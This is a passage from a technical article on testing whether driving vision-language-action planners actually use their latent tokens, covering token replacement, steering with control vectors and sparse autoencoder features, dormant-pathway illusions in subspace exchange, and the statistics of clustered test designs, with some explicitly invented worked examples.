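| With pedestrian | Scene with pedestrian | 4 | 4 |
| With pedestrian | Scene without pedestrian | 5 | 4 |
| Without pedestrian | Scene with pedestrian | 7 | 4 |
| Without pedestrian | Scene without pedestrian | 8 | 8 |

For planner A, the token accounts for 1 metre per second of the slowing and the bypass path for 3. Planner B would seem to ignore the token if the experimenter tested only the scene with the pedestrian, because the token isn't necessary for it to slow there. But the third row shows that the token alone is sufficient to make planner B slow by 4 metres per second.

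These replacements are also fairly natural, because each token comes from almost the same scene, with the same ego state and route command. But in the middle two rows the token conflicts with the images, which could cause unusual behaviour.

An unchanged plan is stronger evidence that the planner ignores the tokens than an unchanged score. Wang and colleagues report scores but not plan shifts, so shuffling ForeDrive's predictions could have moved many trajectories without causing a collision or taking the car off the road. An average score can also hide large effects in a few scenes. If substituting zeros made no difference in 95 per cent of scenes, the average loss of 1.4 points would mean an average loss of 28 points in the remaining 5 per cent. Those might be the scenes in which another road user is about to do something dangerous, so experimenters should also report results for scenes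 that require a reaction.

### Closing the bypass path

If designers want a planner to depend on its latent tokens, they can make other sources of information less useful during training. Viveiros and colleagues did this by hiding the relevant part of the image from LanteRn while still computing the latent vectors from that part. The model then scored 75 per cent with the true latent vectors and 59 per cent when zeros or noise replaced them.

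They also trained it on puzzles about rotating shapes, where the helper image showed the rotation that the model would otherwise have to work out. It scored 86 per cent with the true latent vectors and between 25 and 30 per cent with uninformative ones, where guessing would score 25. So these models can learn to use latent vectors that contain new information.

But LanteRn scored only 33 per cent on the puzzles when it used vectors it generated itself. It had learned to depend on information it couldn't produce. A driving policy could have the same problem if it trained with tokens computed from the true future and then had to predict them on the road.

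Another remedy is to remove the bypass path from the model itself. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) built CVRR, a model that discards all image tokens before it answers. The only image information left is in the hidden states at the question's positions, which the model has repeatedly updated while rereading the image. CVRR scored 81.2 per cent on V\*, slightly above the 79.6 per cent of its base vision-language model. When Park and colleagues removed the bypass path from earlier latent reasoning models and retrained them, their scores fell to between about 36 and 39 per cent. A model that never received the image scored 35.6 per cent in a related test.

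These hidden states are necessary by design, but that doesn't determine what they encode. Before the extra updates, the original model reached 75.4 per cent accuracy using its hidden states at the question positions, and 75.9 per cent when it could also use the image tokens. Most of the visual information had therefore reached those positions during ordinary processing. The repeated updates still seem to help, since retraining CVRR without rereading the image lowered its V\* score by 12.0 points.

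Some driving models have a similar bottleneck. *NTR*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), compresses each camera image into 16 scene tokens and discards the rest of the image features, so a planner without a language model receives 64 visual tokens from four cameras. During training, a second network reconstructs hidden parts of the image features from these tokens alone, which helps the tokens retain more detail. This raised the Rater Feedback Score on Waymo's dataset from 7.71 to 8.00.

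Such a planner can respond to a pedestrian in the images only through the scene tokens. But it also receives the ego state directly, so it could plan mostly from the car's recent motion and make little use of the tokens. The bottleneck doesn't prevent shortcuts either, because the tokens can encode a painted crossing as easily as a pedestrian.

LaST-VLA closes its bypass path only in the first phase of training, so a replacement test on the finished model could show whether it still uses its latent vectors.

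### Testing the latent tokens of VLA driving policies

The decoder outputs and retraining results for OneVL, LaST-VLA, DynVLA and LCDrive don't show how a trained policy responds when only its latent tokens change, so we can't tell from them whether the planner uses those tokens. Each model would need a slightly different replacement.

In *OneVL*, the experimenter would have to replace the hidden states at every layer, because only these change between scenes. Replacing them separately at the four visual positions and the two language positions would show whether the planner uses each group. The experimenter could do the same with the 12 geometry vectors and the 36 motion vectors in LaST-VLA.

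In LCDrive, changing an early prediction of traffic can alter every later action proposal. Letting the model regenerate those proposals would measure the total effect of the change on the final trajectory, while keeping them fixed would measure only the direct effect.

DynVLA may be the easiest to test. Its codes come from a fixed codebook, so each replacement is a code the policy already uses, although some combinations might never occur in practice. Replacing codes could also help explain the failure in which DynVLA wrongly predicted that the car in front would move forward and planned to follow it straight ahead. An experimenter could keep the images and ego codes the same and replace the environment codes with those from a similar scene in which the car in front stays still. If DynVLA then planned to stop or go around the car, the original environment codes had probably caused the mistake.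 If it still planned to drive straight ahead, the cause was more likely the ego codes or its reading of the images.

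## Changing a single quantity inside a token

Replacing a whole token can show that the planner depends on it, but not which part of its content matters. To test a label such as "pedestrian", the experimenter has to change only what the token encodes about the pedestrian.

### Three ways to edit a token

The simplest edit adds a direction to the token:

z′ = z + α × d

Here z is the token, d is the direction under test and α sets the size of the change. The direction can come from a probe's weights, as when Jeon and colleagues corrected predictions of where other vehicles would go. Alternatively, the experimenter can take the difference between the average token from scenes with a pedestrian and the average from scenes without one. Researchers call this difference a control vector or steering vector.

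These methods can give different directions, and a direction that is good for reading a quantity isn't always good for changing it. Suppose a token holds two numbers. The first is the car's speed, plus 1 if there is a pedestrian, and the second is the speed alone. A probe can detect the pedestrian by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But at any given speed, real tokens with and without a pedestrian differ by (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction also lowers the second number, and the planner may respond as if the car were slower.

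A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many candidate directions at once:

z ≈ b + a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each a is the activation of that feature, and b is a constant. To steer with feature i, the experimenter changes its activation to a new value a_i′ and leaves the other activations alone:

z′ = z + (a_i′ − a_i) × d_i

Motzkus and Bernhard made an edit of this kind when they set three features of the planner GTRS to zero.

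A subspace exchange takes the new value from a real scene. The experimenter picks one or more directions that seem to carry the quantity, and copies only that part of the token from a scene with a pedestrian (z₁) into a scene without one (z₀):

z′ = z₀ + P(z₁ − z₀)

P is the projection onto the chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a unit vector u, P(z₁ − z₀) = [u · (z₁ − z₀)]u. The two scenes determine the size of the change, so the experimenter does not choose a strength.

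### What a successful edit looks like

Suppose an experimenter predicts that adding a "pedestrian" direction will slow a car that is travelling at 8 metres per second on an empty road. Here are invented results:

| Strength α | Planned speed | Sideways shift | Planned speed with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 m/s | 0.0 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 1 | 7.1 m/s | 0.0 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 2 | 6.0 m/s | 0.1 m | 7.9 m/s |
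| 3 | 4.8 m/s | 0.1 m | 7.9 m/s |

This edit meets the four criteria for success: the plan changes in the predicted direction, a larger edit has a larger effect, the rest of the plan hardly changes, and edits of the same size in random directions don't have the same effect.

Some of these marks need care when applied to driving. A pedestrian is either there or not, so a planner might reasonably switch abruptly from driving on to stopping once the intervention is strong enough. A graded response is more reasonable to expect for speed or distance. A sideways shift may also be correct, since drivers steer around people. The best way to judge side effects is to compare the plan with the one the same model makes when the experimenter adds a real pedestrian to the scene.

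A random direction can be too weak a control. In a token of 4,096 numbers, it typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any particular direction, so most of a random push may lie along directions that don't affect the planner. A stricter control is the difference between two real tokens that match on pedestrians, rescaled to the same length as the "pedestrian" push. If adding that difference slows the car as much as adding the "pedestrian" direction does, the planner may slow down whenever its token changes.

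### Control vectors in motion forecasters

Earlier work applied this method to motion forecasters, networks that predict where road users will go. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studied three forecasters, which receive past motion, map data and traffic-light states as numbers. They use no cameras or language model and don't plan for an ego vehicle.

Taş and Wagner sorted recorded motion into classes, such as speeds below 25 km/h and above 50 km/h. They subtracted the hidden states of one class from those of its opposite and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single vector. At inference, they added a multiple of this vector to the model's hidden states for past motion.

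In the forecaster RedMotion, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the strength of the edit, with a correlation of 0.988 over changes of up to 50 per cent. When Taş and Wagner computed the vector from SAE features instead, the correlation rose slightly to 0.993, and a strength of −50 lowered the predicted speed by roughly 50 per cent.

It is less clear whether the vector changes only speed. The SAE-based speed vector was only 9.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 7.8 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Taş and Wagner expected this, because all three changes go with faster motion. But someone who steered with the "acceleration" vector and saw cars speed up could equally well label it "speed" or "vehicle". The direction vector also had an unexpected effect in one example, where a strong push to the right made a left-turning car stand still.

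The result also depended on which speed classes Taş and Wagner chose. The correlation was 0.994 with a vector from low to moderate speeds, but 0.355 with one from moderate to high speeds.

Past speed is an input to these models, so editing the states that hold it has much the same effect as giving the model a higher past speed. Speed is a good quantity for checking the method because we know the model has it and should use it. But success with speed doesn't show that the method would work for a quantity the model has to infer, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

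### Feature groups in a one-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, steered a planner that works from the images of a single front camera. It has no language model, so it is not a VLA driving policy. They built the planner themselves and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's dataset of rare events.

The planner's main token is a vector of 384 numbers. It starts as a linear function of the car's last four seconds of motion and the route command (straight, left or right), which the researchers call route intent. Four transformer blocks then add information from 1,024 visual tokens. The planner uses the finished token to produce 50 candidate trajectories, and a scorer picks one. This token is a good one to test because all visual information has to pass through it. However, the car's current speed can also affect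 the trajectories without passing through the token, because the planner outputs accelerations and turning rates and applies them from the last recorded speed.

Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the token after each block, using 415,663 recorded frames. The SAE computes

a = ReLU(TopK(W_enc z̃)), reconstruction = W_dec a

where z̃ is the token after centring and rescaling. TopK keeps the 24 largest of 384 activations and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values that remain. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with a small extra term that revives features that have stopped activating.

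From the last block, they kept the 258 features that were active in 0.5 to 50 per cent of scenes. They linked two features if they tended to be active in the same scenes, with a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four groups, which were most active in slow straight driving (64 features), slow left turns (36), fast straight driving (34) and slow right turns (27). A different clustering method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups, but the result depends on the correlation threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the features merged into one group.

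Gagvani and colleagues measured how well the groups match the route intent by assigning each scene to the group with the highest average activation and labelling each group with the most common intent among its scenes. These labels matched the intent in 98.3 per cent of scenes, although the SAE was never given the intent as a label. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns. These figures imply that roughly 78 to 89 per cent of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would do fairly well. Weighting the three intents equally gives an average accuracy of 93 per cent.

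The larger problem is that the model writes intent into the token before the first block, along with the car's recent speed, which is the other quantity that separates the groups. The SAE found both without labels, which is good evidence that an SAE can recover what a token holds but no evidence that the model inferred an intention from the scene. Running the same analysis on the token before it receives any visual information would show how much of the 98.3 per cent was there from the start.

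### How much comes from the image

Gagvani and colleagues addressed this concern by recombining inputs. They took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three intents and two ego histories, one stationary and one at a steady 5.96 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the SAE features among its sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
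| Ego history alone | 24.0% |
| Interaction of intent and ego history | 16.9% |
| Interactions that involve the image | 18.5% |

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example if a left-turn command changes the features more at a junction than on a motorway. The image therefore contributes to about a third of the variation, and the other two thirds come from the intent and ego history alone.

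Gagvani and colleagues conclude that the features combine visual evidence with the other inputs and don't just copy those inputs forward. The image clearly has an effect, but the interactions could partly come from the SAE itself, because only 24 features can be active at once. A strong visual feature can push an intent feature out of the top 24 even if the token is just the sum of separate contributions from each input.

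The shares also depend on the inputs the researchers chose. If the ego vehicle had been moving in both histories, the share for ego history would probably have been smaller. A small share can still be important. A red light may change only a few features in a few scenes, but a planner that ignored those features would be dangerous.

### Comparing steering with scene edits

The same study tested whether a feature that responds to a hazard in the image also makes the planner brake. This links two tests from earlier sections, editing the image to see what changes the feature and steering the feature to see how the plan changes.

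For the image edits, a vision-language model examined 1,000 scenes and proposed one suitable change for each of 615 scenes, and an image-editing model carried out the changes. The edits included turning 193 green lights red, adding 145 pedestrians and adding 46 stop signs. In one example, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. Some edits failed, including one that put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Gagvani and colleagues don't compare these edits with irrelevant ones, such as a changed shop sign, so some features may have responded to traces of the editing.

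They then amplified each feature in the 64 scenes that activated it most:

a_i′ = max(0, a_i + α × s_i)

The strength α was 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, and the scale s_i was based on the feature's usual activations. The SAE decoded the changed activations into a token, and the planner ran from that token. The best braking feature raised braking by 0.715 standard deviations. Its effect was in the same direction in every scene and grew steadily with strength, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Braking accounted for 71.5 per cent of the feature's total effect on six properties of the output. The best feature for sideways movement was more selective, with 84.8 per cent of its total effect on that movement.

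These figures look good on three of the four criteria. But each comes from the best of 340 features, and among that many, some will score well by luck. The study doesn't compare the features with random directions of equal size, so we don't know how well the best of 340 random directions would score.

The best braking feature also belongs to the group for fast straight driving, whose most typical scenes involve slightly less braking than average. Someone naming the feature from those scenes would probably have called it "cruising" and predicted the opposite effect.

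To compare the two tests, Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. They expected that if adding a hazard to the image raised a feature, raising that feature by hand would increase braking. The direction of a feature's response matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the response and the effect was 0.172, so a feature's response to the hazard accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking.

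The researchers describe this agreement as consistently positive but moderate, and acknowledge that some visually responsive features have no clear effect on braking. A correlation of 0.172 is better described as weak. It supports the claim that some features link hazards to braking, but it is too low to establish what a particular feature does.

The method may understate the connection. A red light changes many features together, and the planner may respond only to the combined change. The researchers also steered each feature in the scenes that activated it most, which may not have been the scenes they edited. Amplifying the features in the edited scenes, first separately and then as a group, would test both explanations.

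Naming features from correlations is risky. Gagvani and colleagues tested 270 features, comparing how each one varied with the plan in ordinary scenes with how the plan changed when they amplified it. For braking, the two relationships had the same sign in 56.7 per cent of features. For the curvature of the path, they matched in only 40.3 per cent, so predicting the direction of the effect from ordinary scenes would have been wrong more often than right.

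The SAE features did have some practical use. A small network that used them to correct the scorer's choices reduced the average displacement error by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. The same network reduced the error by 2.74 per cent when given the original token instead, so most of the gain didn't depend on the SAE.

All of these results are open-loop, so they don't show whether a little extra braking in each plan would add up to a stop or whether the policy would compensate at the next step.

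### Features that two driving backbones share

Another use of SAEs is to compare models. In *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with the same kind of diffusion planner. One is a VLA driving policy that gets its visual features from a vision-language model, and the other uses a vision transformer without a language model. The researchers wanted to know which information the two policies share after training.

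They recorded the 512 numbers that each planner computes just before it outputs a trajectory, and trained an SAE on pairs from the same scene. It splits each vector x into a shared part and a part unique to that policy:

x ≈ W_shared × s + W_unique × u + b

The SAE gives each policy 64 shared features (s) and 16 unique ones (u). It is trained to reconstruct each policy's vector from the other policy's shared features, while the unique features cover what is left over. The vision-only policy's shared features alone accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the vision-language policy's vectors. In the other direction, the figure was 76 per cent.

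Ang and colleagues then trained new policies on different sets of these features. "Complex scenes" is the number of scenes, out of 187, in which a policy scored highly:

| Features available | PDM score | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 83.0 | 33 |
| Shared and vision-only | 86.1 | 37 |
| Shared and vision-language | 86.9 | 86 |
| Shared and both unique sets | 87.5 | 99 |

The unique features therefore contain information that can improve a plan. But the researchers retrained the planners, so each one could learn to use whatever it received. We can't tell from the scores whether the original planners used the same features. Ang and colleagues don't claim strict causal identification. An experimenter could test the original planners by keeping their weights fixed and swapping only the unique features between two scenes.

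The number of features also varies, from 64 in the first row to 96 in the last. Testing a version with 16 extra shared features would show how much of the 3.1 to 3.9 point gain from adding one unique set comes from having more features. Even the best version scored below both original policies (90.8 and 88.9), so either the SAE discarded useful information or the new policies trained less well.

The result for complex scenes is less striking than it looks, because Ang and colleagues chose these scenes from cases where the two original policies had very different scores, and the vision-language policy had won 139 of the 187. We would expect its features to help in the scenes it won. A fairer test would choose complex scenes by their content, without looking at either policy's score.

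### What robot studies add

Researchers have steered VLA models more often in robots than in cars. Most of the robot studies use arms that pick up and place objects, so their results may not carry over to driving, but they include several tests that driving studies lack.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to label a direction before seeing what it does. Part of each transformer layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

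output = f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + …

The vectors w are the same for every input, and only their weights f change. Each w makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so we can read it as a list of those words. Häon and colleagues picked vectors whose lists contained words related to "slow", for example, and set their weights to a constant.

In simulation, OpenVLA moved the arm 28 per cent further on average with clusters of "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by another model, π0-FAST, "slow" led to the slowest movements and "low" to the lowest, but "fast" and "high" had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal motion as fast and high. Random vectors also made little difference, which supports the "slow" and "low" labels.

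The same method could be tried on a VLA driving policy, because it inherits a vocabulary from its language model. An engineer could look for vectors that favour words such as "pedestrian", predict that raising their weights will slow the car, and then test that prediction. The label would come from the vocabulary rather than from driving data, so it couldn't be the result of a correlation between pedestrians and crossings in the recordings.

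Robotics researchers have also linked features to events, such as a gripper closing on an object. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites work by Jin and colleagues, who suppressed SAE features aligned with such events and lowered the success rates of two VLA models. In driving, the event could be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A lower success rate alone wouldn't confirm that a feature represents the event it is named after, since almost any damage to a policy can make it fail. The failures should also occur at that event.

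Grant and colleagues studied five robot VLA models and provide the clearest case of information that is present in a model but often doesn't affect its actions. A linear probe on the late layers identified the category of the instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in every model. Yet when the researchers instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96 per cent of trials on a set of tasks where the scene made the goal obvious.

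Instructions mattered when the scene allowed more than one goal. On another set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 98 to 12 per cent without an instruction. The models also differed, and one of them failed completely without an instruction even on the easier set. It would therefore make sense to test a driving policy's token for the route command at junctions with several exits, because on a straight road the policy could ignore the command and still plan the same path.

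In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the wording of instructions for two robot VLA models and copied activations between the runs, one layer at a time. Both models were fairly insensitive to rephrasing but reacted strongly to swaps of words such as "left" and "right". In one of the models, GR00T N1.7, these swaps had some of the largest effects on the predicted action while changing the overall pattern of activations very little. A small change in a token can therefore have a large effect, so a quantity may be worth testing even if it accounts for little of the token's variation.

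Even a steering result that passes every test above can be mislabelled. Grant and colleagues point out that objects usually appear in the same positions in robot training data, so steering a single feature can't show whether it represents the object or its position. They recorded a real arm's activations during one task and inserted them during another. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials one way and 18 of 26 the other way, while random directions of equal size caused the switch in 1 of 48 trials. But when the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, so the activations encoded a place to reach for rather than the object.

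An edit to a driving token that makes the car stop might mean "pedestrian ahead" or only "stop 12 metres from here". To find out which, an experimenter could make the edit and then move the pedestrian in the scene. If the car still stops at the original point, the token probably encodes a stopping point.

Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single SAE feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because several features carry the same information. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the planner doesn't use a quantity. In the same study, one kind of SAE preserved over 95 per cent of the variance in π0.5's activations, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions cut the robot's success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. So experimenters should check how well the policy drives with the reconstructed token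 before they change any feature in it.

### When an edit uses a dormant pathway

A subspace exchange has a subtler weakness. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an exchange can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model never uses that subspace for the quantity in question. They studied language models, but the same thing could happen in a driving model, as a small example shows.

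Suppose a token has three numbers, and the planner slows the car by

8 × second + 4 × third

metres per second. With a pedestrian, the token is (1, 0, 1) and the car slows by 4. Without one, the token is (0, 0, 0) and the car doesn't slow. The third number therefore does all the work. The planner ignores the first number, although it tracks pedestrians perfectly. The second number is dormant, which means that the planner would respond to it, but it is always 0.

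The experimenter now tests the direction u = (1, 1, 0) / √2, which leaves out the third number. Copying the token's component along u from the pedestrian scene into the empty one gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the car slows by 8 × 0.5 = 4 metres per second. Copying the component from the empty scene into the pedestrian one gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the car slows by −4 + 4 = 0. The exchange works perfectly in both directions, so the experimenter would conclude that u carries information about the pedestrian to the planner.

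The difference between the scenes comes from the first number, and the exchange carries it over to the second number, where it affects the planner. This never happens in normal driving. Testing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because few of them combine the two numbers in this way.

Researchers can check for a dormant pathway by splitting the direction into the part the planner ignores and the part it responds to, then exchanging each separately. In this example, exchanging only the first number doesn't affect the plan, and exchanging only the second doesn't change the token, because that number is 0 in both scenes. An effect that appears only when the two parts are combined into one direction is a sign of a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found such effects in language models on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They don't reject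 the method, as they also showed a case in which a subspace exchange identified a real feature.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check may reject a good explanation. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

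The reply is a good reason not to treat the check as final, but the toy planner still shows that a successful exchange isn't enough. A more direct test for a driving token is to remove a pedestrian from the image of a real scene and measure whether the token changes along the part of the direction that the planner responds to. In the example, the second number would stay at 0, so the label would fail this test.

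The risk also depends on how the experimenter finds the direction. An algorithm that searches for the direction that changes the plan most can easily find a dormant pathway. In this example, the average difference between real tokens with and without a pedestrian is (1, 0, 1). This direction includes the third number and leaves out the dormant second one, so an exchange along it works for the right reason.

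## A test of one claim from start to finish

Suppose the designers of a VLA driving policy claim that one of its latent tokens encodes the risk posed by a crossing pedestrian. The planner receives this token, and it also receives information from the image tokens through a path that bypasses the latent token. This example and its results are invented, and only numbers attributed to a named study are real.

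The experimenter has to define "risk" before testing. Here, it is the deceleration the car needs to stop 2 metres short of the point where the pedestrian will cross, calculated with Yang and colleagues' formula. If nobody will enter the car's path in the next three seconds, the risk is zero. If the crossing point is 18 metres ahead, the risk is 0.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 4 metres per second, and 2 metres per second squared at 8 metres per second.

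This definition uses only positions and speeds, so it can't inherit a correlation from the training data. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing planners without a language model, uses geometry for the same reason. If a misleading correlation holds in every recording, no one can tell from the recordings alone that it is misleading.

### Four explanations and their predictions

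There are three alternatives to this claim. The token might track the car's speed, because drivers in the recordings have usually slowed down by the time someone crosses. The planner might slow whenever the token changes, whatever the change means. Or the token might track the risk without affecting the planner's output.

The experimenter writes down what each explanation predicts, and which patterns would leave the matter undecided:

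| Explanation | Readable beyond ego state | Plan changes on replacement | Specific change on steering | Holds when speed and pedestrians are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed-based shortcut | Little or not at all | Yes, if the speeds differ | Possibly | No |
| Generic signal | Possibly | Yes, but control swaps do the same | No | Possibly |
| Unused information | Yes | No | No | Yes |
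| Undecided: shortcut or failed probe | No | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Undecided: planner may use something else in the token | Yes | Yes | No | Not run |
| Undecided: risk and speed may be mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only weakly |

The risk depends on the square of the speed, which a linear probe can't compute from the speed itself. A speed token that encodes the squared speed could therefore improve the probe slightly without encoding anything about pedestrians, so the baseline should include the squared speed.

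A token that passes all four tests could still encode the risk from anyone crossing the road, not just pedestrians. To justify the word "pedestrian", the experimenter would have to repeat the tests with cyclists. If the results were the same, "crossing road user" would be a better label.

### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and each has a rule for continuing:

| Test | What it needs | Continue if |
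|---|---|---|
| Probe | Recordings | The token explains at least 5 percentage points more of the variation in risk, and the interval excludes zero |
| Replacement | New runs of the planner on recorded scenes | Tokens from risky scenes slow the plan more often than control tokens, and the interval excludes zero |
| Steering | More runs, at several strengths | The slowing grows with strength and is at least twice the control's |
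| Uncorrelated scenes | Simulated scenes | Removing the pedestrian lowers the probe's output at both test speeds, and by more at the higher one |
| Closed loop | Complete simulated drives | This is the last test |

If the probe fails, the experimenter checks that the same procedure can recover something the token is known to hold, then stops before running any simulator tests. The claim is unsupported at that point, but not refuted.

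The experimenter trains the probe and finds the steering direction on half the routes, then tests on the other half. Choosing the test scenes by how well the method works on them would make success almost automatic. Guo and colleagues found this problem in an obvious way to test their own method. They intended to delete objects with a low physical-relevance score and check that the driving plan stayed the same. But a repair that had already masked every such object scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner, whether or not it had masked the right ones.

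### Probing and replacing the token

On the 20 test routes, the ego state, squared speed and route command explain 30 per cent of the variation in risk. Adding the token raises this to 42 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is 4 to 20 percentage points, so the test continues.

The replacement test uses 200 pairs of recorded scenes, 10 from each route. In each pair, a pedestrian poses a high risk in one scene and nobody is crossing in the other. The experimenter copies the token from the risky scene into the safe one and predicts that the planned speed two seconds ahead will fall. As a control, the experimenter instead copies in a token from a different safe scene.

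The plan slows in 150 of the 200 pairs, compared with 100 for the control swaps. We'd expect a control rate of 50 per cent if an unrelated token is as likely to speed the car up as to slow it down.

A token that encodes speed could also produce this result. In the recordings, cars near a crossing pedestrian average 5 metres per second, compared with 8 elsewhere, and there are too few fast approaches to match every pair by speed. Many of the copied tokens therefore come from slower cars.

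### How much 200 pairs are worth

If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the 75 per cent result would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031. The 95 per cent interval would then be 75 per cent plus or minus about 6 points (1.96 × 0.031).

But results from one route tend to agree, as in the probing example. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.3. The design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance, is then

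1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 200 pairs give about as much information as 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent pairs, so the interval widens to about plus or minus 12 points, or 63 to 87 per cent.

The interval for the control swaps is about 37 to 63 per cent, which just touches the interval for the risky-token swaps. This doesn't settle the comparison, because both swaps use the same safe scenes and the comparison depends on how often their results differ. Suppose the plan slows only with the risky token in 65 pairs and only with the control token in 15. The difference is 50 pairs, or 25 points, with an interval of about 10 to 40 points under the same design effect, so the token passes.

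More pairs from the same routes would barely help. With 20 routes and a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of pairs would be equivalent to only 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent ones. Taking 2 pairs from each of 100 routes would still give 200 pairs, but they would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones, and the interval would shrink to plus or minus 7 points.

The experimenter can estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about testing language models, gives a formula for the standard error that uses the actual agreement between results in each cluster, which here is a route. The formula would treat the 200 pairs as independent if results within a route were unrelated, and would treat each route as a single observation if they always agreed.

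A study's conclusion can depend on which unit its significance test treats as independent. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) reanalysed 294 regressions from published paired experiments. The original researchers had found significant effects in 110 of them, but only 74 remained significant when the analysis clustered standard errors by pair. In their main test of Alpamayo v1.5's written reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues cautiously based their significance tests on the 7 simulated runs rather than the 266 steps (38 per run) they compared.

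### Steering the token

The steering direction is the average difference between tokens from risky and safe scenes on the training routes. Adding half of it to tokens from safe test scenes lowers the planned speed by 0.6 metres per second, and adding all of it lowers the speed by 1.3. The control adds the difference between two tokens from safe scenes, rescaled to the same length, and lowers the speed by 0.3. Sideways movement changes by less than 0.1 metres in every case. The token passes the test, so it is unlikely to encode a generic signal.

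Generic signals do occur in real policies. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four VLA driving policies. They measured how much more each edit changed the trajectory than a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had an average effect of 15.65 per cent, while changing its content had an effect of 3.26 per cent. These two policies seem to depend more on the presence of text than on its content.

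Both comparisons would be useful for a latent token. The closest equivalent of a paraphrase may be the token from a frame a tenth of a second earlier, which should hold almost the same content. Blanking the cameras would give a scale for the token's effect. If blanking moves the invented policy's plan by 4 metres on average and the risky token moves it by 0.8 metres, the token's effect is a fifth as large.

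The tests so far have not ruled out speed as an explanation. The steering direction comes from scenes that differ in average speed as well as risk, so it could encode how slowly the car is moving rather than risk.

### Breaking the link between speed and pedestrians

The experimenter builds 40 simulated scenes, each on a different route. The experimenter runs each scene at 4 and 8 metres per second, and at each speed with and without a pedestrian about to cross 18 metres ahead, so speed is no longer correlated with the presence of a pedestrian.

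Some pedestrians in a simulated scene would give the car no reason to brake. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find the positions that matter by adding a hypothetical object to the scene and checking whether the planner's action would change. They use this to decide which parts of a camera image to process at high resolution, but the method also works for choosing test scenes. The experimenter should use a simple braking rule for this check instead of the policy under test, because a policy that misses some pedestrians would leave out the scenes where it fails.

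The probe now receives only the token, and the experimenter doesn't retrain it on the new scenes. These are the invented average outputs, in metres per second squared:

| Speed | Pedestrian | True risk | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | No | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 m/s | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 m/s | No | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 8 m/s | Yes | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Removing the pedestrian lowers the output by 0.3 at the lower speed and 1.3 at the higher one. This is expected if the token encodes risk, but not if it encodes speed alone. If it encoded only the pedestrian's presence, the drop would be about the same at both speeds.

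The token could still hold both risk and speed while the planner uses only the speed. To check this, the experimenter repeats the replacement test in these scenes, copying the token from the version with a pedestrian into the version without one at the same speed. The planned speed drops by 0.2 metres per second at the lower speed and 0.9 at the higher one, while control swaps change it by less than 0.1. The car's speed is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the effect.

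### Applying the same change while the car drives

All of these tests examine one plan at a time. Over a full drive, the bypass path might correct a mistake in the token before it matters, or small changes could add up from one plan to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues found that an effect on individual plans can be too small to detect when the car drives. The instruction to accelerate lengthened Alpamayo v1.5's individual plans, but after 5.9 seconds of driving the car was only 0.2 metres further ahead than normal, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.6 to 1.1 metres.

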